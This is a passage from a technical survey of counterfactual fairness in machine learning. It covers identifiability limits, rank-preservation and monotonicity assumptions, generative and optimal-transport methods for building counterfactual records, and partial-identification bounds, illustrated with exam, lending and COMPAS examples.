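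Ibeling and Icard prove that an analyst cannot, in general, test an assumption that rules out the unwanted models and then rely on it. In their version of the theorem, the models whose counterfactuals follow from experiments form a "meager" set, which is negligible in a topological sense. Models outside the set lie arbitrarily close to every model in it. Any assumption that would generally let experiments determine counterfactual probabilities is therefore statistically unverifiable. A statistical test may refute it, but none can reliably confirm it when it is true. This holds even if the analyst knows the order in time of all the variables.

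The theorem leaves some counterfactual questions answerable. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* separates questions about potential outcomes taken one at a time from questions about their joint distribution. For example, the average score that members of group 0 would have had in group 1 is 70, and finding it requires only the distribution of X(1). A question about applicants who scored 75 poses a problem because a score is an effect of group, so the question involves X(0) and X(1) together.

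Plečko and Bareinboim make the same distinction. Under their standard causal model, the graph and the data identify effects averaged over a group, or over people who share features that A does not affect. They generally do not identify effects for people who share particular values of features that A does affect.

### Additive noise and rank preservation

To get a single answer for an individual, an analyst has to assume something about the cross-world dependence. The simplest choice is additive noise, X = g(A) + U, where each person would keep the same U in either group. Under this assumption, moving from group 0 to group 1 would change everyone's score by the same amount. Kusner and colleagues rely on it for Fair Add.

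Comparing the residuals in the two groups tests part of this assumption, and the exam scores fail that test because their standard deviations differ. If both had been 10, the scores could have passed, but r could still have had any value.

Additive noise is implausible when obstacles vary from person to person. For example, being female may lower a student's score more at a school that steers girls away from advanced mathematics than at other schools. Additive noise is also implausible when a test has a maximum score, because someone near the maximum cannot gain 20 points.

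A more flexible version, X = g(A) + s(A) × U with s(A) positive, allows the groups to have different spreads. The applicant who scored 75 then stays 2.5 standard deviations above the group mean and would have scored 82.5.

Both versions are special cases of rank preservation. Here X = f(A, U), where f is strictly increasing in a single continuous U, so people stand in the same order whichever group they are in. If A is unconfounded, this is enough to identify the counterfactual:

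1. The share of group 0 that scored below the applicant equals the share of people whose U is below hers.
2. U has the same distribution in group 1, so the same share of group 1 must lie below her counterfactual score.
3. Her counterfactual score is therefore x' = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x)), where F₀ and F₁ give the share of each group at or below a score.

A score of 75 is higher than 99.4 percent of scores in group 0, and the score at the same percentile in group 1 is 82.5.

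If A is assumed to be unconfounded and there is only one continuous feature, no part of rank preservation is testable. Silva points out that any continuous distribution can be written as Fₐ⁻¹(U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. A rank-preserving equation therefore fits any two groups perfectly, including two groups generated with r = 0. Silva warns that U, which is just a percentile in this equation, is a mathematical construct, and a perfect fit is no reason to think a person would have kept the same percentile in the other group.

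Rank preservation also implies that two people's scores would keep the same order in the counterfactual. Suppose a girl whose school discouraged her from mathematics scored slightly below a girl whose school encouraged her. Had both been boys, the first might well have scored higher than the second. If discrimination affects some people more than others, we should expect reversals like this one, and they are often the cases a fairness criterion is supposed to address.

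### When group membership never lowers a result

Monotonicity can also mean that belonging to group 1 never lowers anyone's result. Silva made this kind of assumption about the applicant with a disability. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge in a footnote that assuming monotonicity can make otherwise unidentifiable quantities identifiable.

This version is enough for a yes-or-no result. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, 40 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1 passed. If nobody would pass in group 0 but fail in group 1, then 10 percent of people would pass only in group 1. They are among the 60 percent who would fail in group 0, so an applicant in group 0 who failed would have had a one in six chance of passing in group 1. The full equation for scores gave the same answer. Without monotonicity, any chance from one in six to five in six would fit the same pass rates.

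The assumption establishes much less about a numerical score. It implies only that the applicant who scored 75 would have scored at least 75 in group 1.

It does have a testable consequence, which is that the share of people above any cutoff must be at least as large in group 1 as in group 0. The two exam distributions violate this condition for cutoffs above 90, where group 0's wider spread outweighs its lower mean. Only about 3 in 100,000 members of group 0 score that high, so an ordinary sample would not reveal the violation.

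Monotonicity is doubtful when membership in a group hurts some people and helps others. For example, women in a male-dominated field may face discrimination on the whole, while a few benefit from scholarships open only to women.

### Invertible models and exogenous isomorphism

The averaging formula for the most accurate fair predictor assumed invertibility, which means that X and A together reveal U. For this to hold, a person's record must capture everything that affects their features, including luck, and all of it would have to be the same had they been in the other group. The assumption fails when the record shows only "pass" or "fail", and it is doubtful when their luck on the day would have been different in the other group.

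Invertibility guarantees that each person has one counterfactual but does not determine what it is. The exam model is invertible, with a single background variable, at both r = 1 and r = −1, and both models of the startup are invertible too. More counterfactuals are possible when there are several features. Suppose verbal and mathematics scores are independent and standard normal among both boys and girls. An invertible model in which a change of sex leaves both scores alone then produces the same data as one in which it swaps them. In the second model, a girl with excellent verbal scores would have been a boy with excellent mathematics scores.

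In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) study what must be added to the data to answer counterfactual questions. They call two models exogenously isomorphic if relabeling the background variables turns one into the other. The relabeling must be one-to-one, treat each background variable separately, and preserve both the distribution and the equations' outputs. For example, it makes no difference whether a model measures U in points or in percentiles. Chen and Du prove that exogenously isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual question, so an analyst needs to determine a model only up to such a relabeling.

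For invertible models with a known causal order and data distribution, specifying what Chen and Du call the counterfactual transport is enough to determine the counterfactual. This rule converts a feature's value under one set of causes into its value under another. In the exam example, it turns 75 into 82.5, so assuming the transport amounts to assuming the answer. Chen and Du acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify in practice.

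Their more practical result replaces the transport with conditions on the equations. Every counterfactual question has a single answer if:

- the causal order of the variables is known;
- the background variables are independent of one another;
- the observed distribution is known and has a positive density everywhere;
- each equation is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in its own background variable, in the same direction whatever the values of its causes.

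When a feature has several components, such as verbal and mathematics scores, the last condition applies to them one at a time in a fixed order, which excludes the swap. The condition also excludes the alternative startup model, in which performance rises with U₁ among women and falls with it among men. A correlation of 0.8 between the potential exam scores is also impossible, because a score would then depend on two background variables instead of one. The only remaining answer for the applicant with 75 is 82.5. The theorem does not cover a protected attribute with two values, because such an attribute has no density, but the percentile argument still works if A is unconfounded and scores have a positive density within each group.

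These conditions mean that rank is preserved on each feature among people with the same values of its causes. If sex, earlier grades and exam score all affect the first-year grade, a student who did better than 80 percent of the students who matched her on all three would also have done better than 80 percent of the corresponding male students if she had been male.

Data provide little evidence about whether the independence condition holds. When the graph contains every arrow that the causal order allows, an analyst can compute each person's percentile on each feature among people with the same earlier features. These percentiles are independent by construction, so their independence is not evidence for the model. A graph that omits some of these arrows has testable consequences, and experiments on features other than A can also test the model. The independence condition is implausible if,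 for example, family income influences both earlier grades and exam scores but is missing from the model.

Chen and Du used artificial data with known counterfactuals to test neural networks built on these conditions. In one set of 50 simulated models with three to eight variables, one type of network had a root-mean-square error of 0.46. The error was 0.79 when they reversed the causal order, 0.67 when they dropped the restriction on the form of the equations, and 0.53 when they allowed dependent background variables. Nobody could calculate these errors for law school applicants, so a school could not use them to detect that its assumptions were wrong.

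### Whether the criterion is still useful

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that these results cast doubt on using counterfactual fairness to detect bias in any practical setting. An auditor would need the complete causal model, which they consider orders of magnitude more demanding than needing a causal graph. Specifying that model would require knowing decision-makers' intentions, or companies' internal systems and strategic secrets. They prefer measures of average effects that an auditor can identify from the graph and the data.

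Kusner and colleagues had already conceded that such models rest on conjectures. They also objected that criteria based on averages protect individuals only under a further counterfactual assumption, which usually goes unstated, and that objection applies here too.

Silva writes that he would rather use purely statistical conditions but sees no way to do so. He thinks any argument that such a condition ensures counterfactual fairness contains a hidden assumption about the cross-world dependence. He takes seriously Philip Dawid's criticism that counterfactual assumptions are metaphysical because no experiment could falsify some of their most general implications. Silva shares Dawid's dislike of using counterfactuals unnecessarily, but notes that even Dawid accepts that some problems need them. When the assumptions do not determine a single answer, Silva favors reporting a range.

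The objection is strongest against audits. An auditor who certifies the startup's salaries as counterfactually fair is certifying only that they are fair if r = 1. Someone building a predictor is in a better position because they know the prediction formula and don't need to know how an executive thinks, although the equations for the features are still conjectures.

The builder can also ask how much harm a wrong conjecture would do. Suppose the school assumes r = 1 and replaces each applicant's score with the average of her actual score and her supposed score in the other group. The applicant with 75 gets (75 + 82.5)/2 = 78.75. The table shows the root-mean-square change, in points, that a change of group would cause:

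| True r | Change in the raw score | Change in the averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 21.1 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 22.9 | 10.6 |
| −1 | 25.0 | 15.0 |

The averaged score is exactly fair only at r = 1, but at every value of r it depends less on group than the raw score does. This supports Kusner and colleagues' view that a provisional model can be worth using. But most of the improvement comes from removing the 20-point gap between the group means, which the school can observe without assuming anything about r. If the two groups had the same distribution of scores, the averaged score would equal the raw score, even if a change of group would greatly alter individual scores.

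## Counterfactuals produced by learned models and matching maps

The exam example has one feature and short equations, but a hospital record can have hundreds of thousands of features, and nobody could write down how a patient's race or sex affected each one. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) had 368,117 features per patient, so they trained neural networks to replace the equations. Other researchers use no equations and match one group's features to the other's by rank or distance.

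Learned models and matching maps both give each person a definite counterfactual record. The data alone do not determine that record, so part of it comes from the method.

### Encoders and decoders

Pfohl and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each record into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the record from them. These numbers play the role of the background variables, U. Generating a counterfactual follows the same three steps as with a known equation:

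1. The encoder takes a person's features X and group A and returns a probability distribution over U.
2. The analyst draws a value of U from that distribution and changes the group to a'.
3. The decoder takes U and a' and returns counterfactual features.

Training uses only actual records and minimizes the error in reconstructing them, plus a penalty that keeps U close to a standard normal distribution, both overall and within each group. The within-group part pushes U toward independence from A. Without it, the encoder could copy an applicant's raw exam score into U and the decoder could copy it back out. The reconstruction would be perfect, but every counterfactual score would equal the actual one, as in a flip test. The penalty discourages this because raw scores average 50 in one group and 70 in the other.

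*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang and Guo, 2023) presents a similar system called CLAIRE. Its encoder receives X and the outcome Y, and only its decoder receives A. One version penalizes differences between the groups' distributions of U. Another trains an extra network to predict the group from U, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. CLAIRE then decodes 20 draws of U for each person and combines the results, for example by averaging. Averaging hides any uncertainty about the counterfactual. In the exam example with r = 0.5, it would replace the applicant's plausible range of 68 to 85 with a single score of about 76.

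Ma, Zhang and Guo designed CLAIRE for cases where nobody knows the causal model, although they concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without one. CLAIRE still relies on the causal assumptions that nothing causes A and that the direct causes of Y predict Y in the same way in every group.

Both systems use the generated records to train a predictor. CLAIRE makes its predictions from internal representations of the records, and it penalizes differences between the representations of a person's actual and generated records. Pfohl and colleagues penalize differences between the predictions for the two records, but only where the generated outcome matches the actual one. A patient who would have died in one group and survived in the other may therefore receive a different risk score in each.

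### A perfect fit with the wrong counterfactuals

The exam example shows how little the training data can settle. Suppose both of the following autoencoders encode scores in group 0 as U = (X − 50)/10 and decode them as 50 + 10U. They differ only in group 1:

| | Autoencoder 1 | Autoencoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding in group 1 | U = (X − 70)/5 | U = (70 − X)/5 |
| Decoding in group 1 | X = 70 + 5U | X = 70 − 5U |
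| Counterfactual for a 75 in group 0 | 82.5 | 57.5 |

Each one reproduces every actual score exactly, with U standard normal in both groups. They therefore have the same reconstruction error and penalties, and more data would not distinguish them.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a learned model can match the observed distribution and still differ arbitrarily from the process that produced it, so a predictor that looks fair under the model may be unfair in reality. They say the same of the 2017 method, and they do not claim that their autoencoder finds the true counterfactuals.

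They used records of 129,633 hospital patients to predict deaths in hospital and stays of at least seven days. With race and ethnicity as the protected attribute, strengthening the fairness penalty on the length-of-stay model cut the measured gap between actual and counterfactual predictions to about a thousandth of its initial size. The model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it, was 0.843, compared with 0.851 for an ordinary model. For deaths, the AUC fell from 0.893 to 0.800. The same autoencoder generated the counterfactuals for training and testing, so the smaller gap shows that the penalty worked on that autoencoder's records, but it is not evidence about what would have happened to the patients.

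In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues raise the related objection that an autoencoder method needs strong structural assumptions to get around the identification problem.

### Adversarial networks

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid inferring U. Their system, GCFN, trains two networks against each other:

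1. A generator takes a person's features and group and returns two versions of the features that A may affect, one for each group.
2. The program replaces the generated version for the person's actual group with the real features.
3. A discriminator receives the pair and estimates which version is real.
4. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and changing the generator so that the discriminator becomes less accurate.

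At the optimum, the features generated for people in group 0 have the same distribution as the real features of comparable people in group 1. This assumes that A is unconfounded once the analyst accounts for features that A does not affect, and that both groups occur at every value of those features.

Many different generators could achieve this match. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues prove that only two smooth solutions remain when a single feature is affected and it strictly rises or falls with one background variable. One solution preserves each person's rank, which gives 82.5 for the applicant who scored 75, and the other reverses it, which gives 57.5. The starting weights and the training algorithm determine which one the generator reaches, so "consistent" in the title means consistent up to this choice.

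The average gap between the two solutions is at most twice the feature's standard deviation in the other group. In the exam example, this limit is 10 points and the actual average is about 8, but the gap for this applicant is 25. To address this, GCFN trains ten generators and penalizes the predictor for the largest unfairness any of them produces. This accounts for both solutions only if each is learned by at least one generator.

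GCFN also leaves A out of the predictor's inputs, on the grounds that including it could only make predictions less fair. The red car example shows that this is wrong, because the fair insurer needed race as an input to cancel the effect of race. In the exam example, a predictor that receives only the score must give 75 and 82.5 the same prediction to be exactly fair. It must also give 82.5 and 86.25 the same prediction, because someone in group 0 who scored 82.5 would have scored 86.25 in group 1. The same reasoning applies to each new score, so the only continuous predictor that is exactly fair gives everyone the same prediction. With several features, the effects of A may cancel in some combinations, and GCFN's adjustable penalty also permits some unfairness.

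### Neural causal models

A neural causal model is a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher and colleagues (2025) train one network to produce X from A and random noise, which serves as U. A second network infers plausible values of U from an actual record. They train both networks to give the same joint distribution of X, A and U, which also makes U independent of A.

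They add a consistency term that averages the counterfactual features over the whole population. If everyone's group changed to a', their features should have the same distribution as the actual features of group a'. The term can correct errors in the inference network, but both exam autoencoders would satisfy it, because reversing the ranks doesn't change the group's distribution.

When the data don't determine the counterfactual, Kher and colleagues offer an optional "near-world" penalty on the distance between actual and counterfactual records. For the applicant who scored 75, it favors 82.5 over 57.5. They report that the penalty produces counterfactuals closer to intuition, which is a reason to prefer an answer but not evidence that it is true. If the penalty is too strong, it will pull the generated record toward the actual one and understate the effect of group.

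### Quantile matching and optimal transport

With one feature, quantile matching applies the rank-preserving formula x' = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x)), which keeps each person's percentile and requires no neural network. It therefore gives the same answer whatever the correlation r between potential scores. If a simulation generated people with r = 0, quantile matching would still return 82.5 for the applicant who scored 75, although her true counterfactual score would average 70. With unlimited data, its root-mean-square error for members of group 0 is 5√(2(1 − r)) points, which is 0 at r = 1, about 3.2 at r = 0.8 and about 7.1 at r = 0.

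Quantile matching relies on ranking people, but there is no single way to rank them on several features at once. Optimal transport instead moves one group's distribution onto the other's in the way that minimizes the average squared distance between old and new records. For the exam scores, the average squared change is 525 − 100r, which is smallest at r = 1, so optimal transport gives the same answer as quantile matching. But the definition of a counterfactual does not require a change of group to alter people's features as little as possible.

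The counterfactuals that transport assigns can also depend on the units. Suppose two applicants in group 0 have exam scores and grade-point averages of (60, 3.8) and (70, 3.0), and two in group 1 have (72, 3.1) and (82, 3.9). In raw units the exam score dominates, so transport pairs the applicant who scored 60 with the one who scored 72, and 70 with 82. If the analyst counts one grade point as 20 exam points, transport pairs 60 with 82 and 70 with 72 instead, which changes both applicants' counterfactuals.

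### Matching across a sequence of decisions

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends quantile matching to sequential decisions. They apply the method to PowerED, a study that aimed to reduce opioid misuse. Each week for 12 weeks, an algorithm assigned each patient a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counselor.

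Suppose a patient in group 0 reports a pain score at the 80th percentile of her group. If the 80th percentile in group 1 is 7, then her counterfactual score is 7. The next week, her score is at the 60th percentile among people in group 0 who had the same previous score and received the same type of call. Her new counterfactual score is the 60th percentile score among people in group 1 who previously scored 7 and received that type of call. Because each week's counterfactual depends on the previous one, an error in one week carries over into the next.

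The decision rule receives the patient's estimated scores under every group, and it learns from rewards averaged across the groups, weighted by group size. If the estimates are right, the rule's inputs for her would be the same whichever group she belonged to.

Zhang and colleagues assume that each score and reward strictly increases with a single noise variable of its own. This is weaker than assuming additive noise, as an earlier method did, but it still requires people to keep their rank. Ties are also a problem if patients report pain in whole numbers, because one score then covers a range of ranks.

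### Transport that leaves unfairness in place

A transport map can match the distributions of two groups and still give the wrong counterfactuals. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* includes a simulation in which ability, V, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The feature X equals V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other, so ability raises X in the first group and lowers it in the second. The outcome is X plus a tiny error.

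Across the population, the two distributions of X differ only by a shift of 1. A transport method that ignores ability therefore moves each group's predictions halfway toward the other's, giving X − 0.5 in one group and X + 0.5 in the other. The two groups' predictions then have the same distribution, but people with an ability of 0.9 receive an average prediction of 0.4 in one group and −0.4 in the other. In the experiment, this method left 25 percent of the original counterfactual unfairness, as the equations predict. Transport among people of equal ability removed all of it, but the root-mean-square error was 18 percent higher. This second method relied on each person's true ability, which the simulation supplied but which would not be available in practice.

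Ability rarely raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other, but transport can also fail without such a reversal. In Plečko and Bareinboim's startup example, the executive's bias in favor of men cancels out women's better performance, so men's and women's salaries have the same distribution. The optimal transport map between them therefore leaves every salary unchanged, and women are still paid less than men for equal performance.

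### Which experiments had true counterfactuals

Only simulations supply true counterfactuals, because the researchers write the equations.

| Method | Central assumption | True counterfactuals known | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues | U independent of A | None | Hospital records |
| CLAIRE | U independent of A; nothing causes A | Synthetic data | Law school, Adult |
| GCFN | A unconfounded given other features; strict monotonicity | Three simulated datasets | Adult, COMPAS |
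| Kher and colleagues | U independent of A; optional near-world penalty | Synthetic insurance data | Crime data |
| *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* | Ability recoverable from X and A; other noise redrawn | Synthetic data | Law school |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores and rewards strictly increase in one noise variable | Simulated decisions | PowerED |

For the law school data, Ma, Zhang and Guo treated the 2017 knowledge model as the truth. CLAIRE had an RMSE of about 0.91, the same as a model that only left out race. A predictor that used the inferred knowledge had an RMSE of 0.932. Changing race moved the distribution of CLAIRE's predictions by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.02, compared with 10.1 for the model without race. On Adult, CLAIRE was 78 percent accurate. The predictor that used only inferred background variables was 74.5 percent accurate, no better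 than giving everyone the same answer. These are good results if the assumed models are right, although the fairness scores compare only whole distributions.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues compared generated features with true ones. GCFN's squared errors on the three simulated datasets were 0.14, 0.05 and 0.08, scaled so that leaving the features unchanged scores 1. But the simulated noise had a variance of only 0.01. With so little variation among otherwise similar people, preserving and reversing ranks give nearly the same features, so the test provides little evidence of whether GCFN learned the correct mapping.

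On COMPAS, GCFN wrongly predicted reoffending for 35.2 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 42.0 percent for the official score. It missed 30.3 percent of those who did reoffend, compared with 26.9 percent for the official score. These group error rates do not measure counterfactual fairness.

Kher and colleagues had exact counterfactuals for their synthetic insurance data, but the comparison they published was between fairness penalties. They trained predictors on records from their own generator, using either their penalty or an older one. Their penalty gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness. It compares full distributions of predictions, so it can detect differences in spread that a comparison of averages would miss. The experiment does not show that their generator produces more accurate counterfactuals than its rivals.

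In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a change of group would alter a decision. Their method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, and it became fairer as the training sample grew from 100 to 2,000 people. It earned less reward than methods that ignored fairness.

The PowERED data covered only 207 patients. When education was the protected attribute, changing a patient's group would have altered 45 percent of decisions under a rule that used education directly, 17 percent under one that left it out and 11 percent under Zhang and colleagues' method. For sex, the figures were 66, 6 and 9 percent, so leaving sex out did slightly better than their method. Zhang and colleagues' own procedure supplied the counterfactuals for this test, which gives their method an advantage, as they partly acknowledge. The estimated rewards differed little between methods,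 ranging from about 56.9 to 57.5, even though one method chose calls at random.

### Groups with few records

Ma, Zhang and Guo also tested CLAIRE on synthetic data with four groups, containing 50, 40, 5 and 5 percent of people. They compared it with a predictor whose causal model wrongly left out an effect of group membership, as might happen when a group is too small for the effect to show. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between predictions when group membership is changed from the largest group to another, using the true counterfactuals.

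| Predictor | To the 40 percent group | To a 5 percent group |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred U, correct causal model | 1.10 | 2.55 |
| Inferred U, effect of group left out | 1.24 | 3.62 |
| CLAIRE, adversarial version | 1.11 | 2.49 |

The wrong model did much more damage in the small group, while CLAIRE performed about as well as the predictor with the correct model. But Ma, Zhang and Guo also gave group membership a much larger effect in the small groups, so the test does not separate the effect of having few records from the effect of a large difference. The test also does not cover a group with no records at some values of U, where a decoder would still return features but no training record would have constrained them.

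Transport within bands of equal ability has a more visible problem, because a band may contain nobody from one of the groups. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* limits the probability that its fairness guarantee fails for this reason to

K × L × exp(−nw/(8L)),

where K is the number of groups, L the number of bands, n the sample size and w the smallest group's share of the population. With 20,000 students, two groups and 19 bands, the limit is about 5 percent if the smaller group makes up 5 percent of students. If it makes up 2.5 percent, the expression exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Wider bands would make the expression smaller, at a cost in precision.

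## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for an unidentified criterion

Data may rule out some answers about an individual's counterfactual even when they do not determine it. For example, a lender's approval rates can prove that changing applicants' group would reverse at least a fifth of its decisions, without identifying anyone whose decision would change.

### A yes-or-no decision

Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of applicants in group 1 and 40 percent in group 0. Suppose also that A is unconfounded, so that these would be the approval rates if everyone belonged to group 1 or everyone to group 0. Let b be the share of people who would get a loan in either group. Then a share of 0.6 − b would get one only in group 1, and 0.4 − b only in group 0. The share of people whose result depends on their group is

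(0.6 − b) + (0.4 − b) = 1 − 2b.

The share b cannot exceed 0.4, and it can be zero because the two approval rates sum to no more than 1. Between 20 and 100 percent of results therefore depend on group.

| Approved in both groups | Only in group 1 | Only in group 0 | Refused in both | Result depends on group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 24% | 36% | 16% | 24% | 52% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

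All three rows fit the lender's records perfectly. The first is correct if belonging to group 1 never causes anyone to be refused a loan, and the second is correct if a person's two results are unrelated. In every row, the decisions are counterfactually unfair to at least a fifth of people.

With approval rates p₁ and p₀, the share of applicants whose result would change lies between |p₁ − p₀| and the smaller of p₁ + p₀ and 2 − p₁ − p₀. Rates of 0.5 and 0.3 give a range of 0.2 to 0.8. Rates of 0.95 and 0.90 give only 0.05 to 0.15, because the lender refuses so few people that few results could change. If both rates are 0.5, the share could be anything from 0 to 1.

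These bounds assume that A is unconfounded. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) restates older bounds that do not need this assumption. Without it, and with groups of equal size, the approval rate if everyone were in group 1 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The share of people whose result depends on their group could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because nothing limits the result each person would have had in the other group.

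### Bounds from a causal graph

Most predictors use features that A affects, so a bound has to allow for changes in those features too. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) derived such bounds in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*. Their method needs discrete data and a causal graph with no hidden common causes. For people with a given profile of recorded features, it bounds how much their chance of approval would change if they had been in the other group.

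Wu and colleagues show that the difference is unidentified if and only if the profile includes a feature that A affects and that in turn affects the prediction. If M is the only such feature, and the prediction depends only on M and A, the bounds are

min P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a', M = m') ≤ P(Ŷ(a') = 1 | A = a, M = m) ≤ max P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a', M = m'),

where the minimum and maximum are over all possible values m'. In other words, the method replaces the unknown counterfactual feature with the value least or most favorable to approval.

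Suppose M indicates whether an applicant has a degree. In group 1, the lender approves 70 percent of applicants with a degree and 30 percent of those without. An applicant in group 0 without a degree also has a 30 percent chance of approval. Had she been in group 1, her chance would have been between 30 and 70 percent, depending on how likely she would have been to have a degree. Being in group 1 would therefore have raised her chance by between 0 and 40 percentage points.

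This calculation ignores how common degrees are. If 50 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0 have a degree, then between two in seven and five in seven of the people without a degree in group 0 would have had one in group 1. The difference is therefore between 11 and 29 points, which is enough to establish unfairness. *PC-Fairness* (2019), a follow-up that also covers path-dependent fairness, computes bounds by constrained optimization, which can use this kind of information.

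Wu and colleagues tested their bounds on 100,000 simulated records for which they knew the true answers. They call a predictor fair if the difference is at most 0.05 in either direction. The verdict is therefore fair if the whole interval between the bounds lies within this tolerance, unfair if it all lies beyond the tolerance on one side, and undecided otherwise.

| Profile | Lowest | Highest | True difference | Verdict |
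|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.399 | 0.328 | Unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.471 | 0.467 | Unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 | 0.147 | −0.038 | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.374 | 0.145 | Unfair |

The decisions are fair to people with profile 3, but the interval is too wide to show this. The true difference for profile 4 is at the bottom of its interval, so an auditor who reported the midpoint would have overstated the unfairness by more than 11 points.

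The bounds can also constrain a new predictor. Wu and colleagues take an existing classifier and change some of its decisions at random, choosing the probabilities by linear programming. The program minimizes errors while keeping both ends of every interval within the tolerance. On the Adult data, the resulting predictor was 69.5 percent accurate, compared with 77.2 percent for an ordinary logistic regression and 66.9 percent for a model that used only features that sex does not affect.

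A predictor built from additive-noise residuals did badly in the simulation. For one profile, a change of group would have reversed every decision. But every recorded variable was binary, and additive-noise equations describe binary variables poorly, so the result is weak evidence of how the predictor would perform on exam scores.

### Sampling models that fit the data

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, allows hidden common causes. If the recorded variables have finitely many values, the unknown background variables can be replaced by ones that also have finitely many values, without changing the data distribution or the fairness measure. For four binary variables linked by hidden causes, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values for each background variable are enough. The procedure has four steps:

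1. Use a causal discovery algorithm to find graphs that fit the dependencies in the data, and discard those that contradict background knowledge.
2. For each remaining graph, draw background values for every person, along with equations and a distribution for the background variables that fit the records. This uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one part of the model at a time while holding the others fixed.
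3. Calculate the fairness measure from the model just drawn.
4. Repeat the draws thousands of times and report the middle 95 percent of the results.

Rho and colleagues applied this to COMPAS risk scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score. But the graph they used has no path of arrows from race to the score, so the estimated effect of race is exactly zero and the score counts as counterfactually fair. They attribute the gap to a "spurious effect" (an association due to common causes), with an interval of 23.5 to 27.7 points. They describe this effect as what would happen to a person whose race changed, but their formula compares different people after assigning them all the same race.

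The effect of race is zero because the graph omits certain arrows, so this result is only as credible as those omissions. The paper's introductory example includes an arrow from race to prior criminal record, to represent judges who are stricter because of racial bias. In a graph with that arrow and another from criminal record to the score, the effect of race would no longer be zero by construction.

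The results for sex are less certain. The table shows how much a woman's chance of a high score would have changed if she had been a man.

| Prior offenses | Current charge | 95 percent interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | Misdemeanor | 7.9 to 47.4 |
| Two or fewer | Felony | −6.3 to 31.0 |
| More than two | Misdemeanor | −35.6 to 6.6 |
| More than two | Felony | −40.8 to −2.0 |

The first and last intervals exclude zero, but with a tolerance of 5 points only the first would establish unfairness. Rho and colleagues conclude that being male would raise the score of women with few prior offenses and lower it for women with many. Part of this pattern may come from sorting prior offenses into two categories, since being male could not have moved a woman below the lower category or above the higher one.

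A 95 percent interval is also narrower than the full range of answers that fit the data. Suppose the lender with approval rates of 60 and 40 percent had unlimited records. An analyst whose prior spread b evenly between 0 and 0.4 would report that between 22 and 98 percent of results depend on group. Another analyst, with a prior concentrated near b = 0.24, would report a narrow interval around 52 percent. Neither could use the data to tell which prior was better. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the lowest and highest draws, although their published COMPAS intervals leave out the most extreme 5 percent of draws.

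Faster computation does not remove this difficulty. Bellot and Dhir trained a neural network on simulated causal models, using a prior that gives some weight to every kind of model with discrete variables. The network takes a dataset and returns a distribution over the answers to a causal question, so nobody has to run a new sampler each time. They tested it on systems of two binary variables, none of them a fairness problem:

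| Records | Width, Gibbs sampling | Width, network | Time, Gibbs sampling | Time, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1,095 ms | 7 ms |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1,521 ms | 25 ms |

Both methods' intervals contained the full range of possible answers in nearly every run. The network was much faster. Using eight times as many records narrowed the network's intervals by only 0.04. Most of the remaining width comes from what such data cannot determine, however many records there are.

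### Correlated errors

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how unfair a predictor could become if a hidden factor, such as family support, influenced several features at once. In their law school model, race (A) affects earlier grades (G), and both affect the entrance exam score (L). In its simplest form, the model is

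G = αA + ε₁ and L = βA + γG + ε₂.

A hidden factor that influences both grades and exam scores makes the errors ε₁ and ε₂ correlated. The analyst chooses the largest correlation to consider and then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the equations as if the errors were independent, and train a predictor on the residuals.
2. Refit the equations with the errors given a fixed correlation.
3. Use the refitted equations to calculate each student's counterfactual grades and exam score.
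4. Apply the original predictor to the counterfactual record, and average the squared change in its predictions over all students.

With three or more features, a computer has to search for the worst set of correlations, because setting them all to the maximum may be impossible. For example, if one error is equally correlated with two others, and those two are uncorrelated with each other, its correlation with each cannot exceed 0.71.

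The analysis produces a curve of worst-case unfairness against the strength of hidden confounding. An analyst can read off the worst-case unfairness at a plausible strength, or find the strength at which it becomes unacceptable and ask experts whether confounding that strong is realistic.

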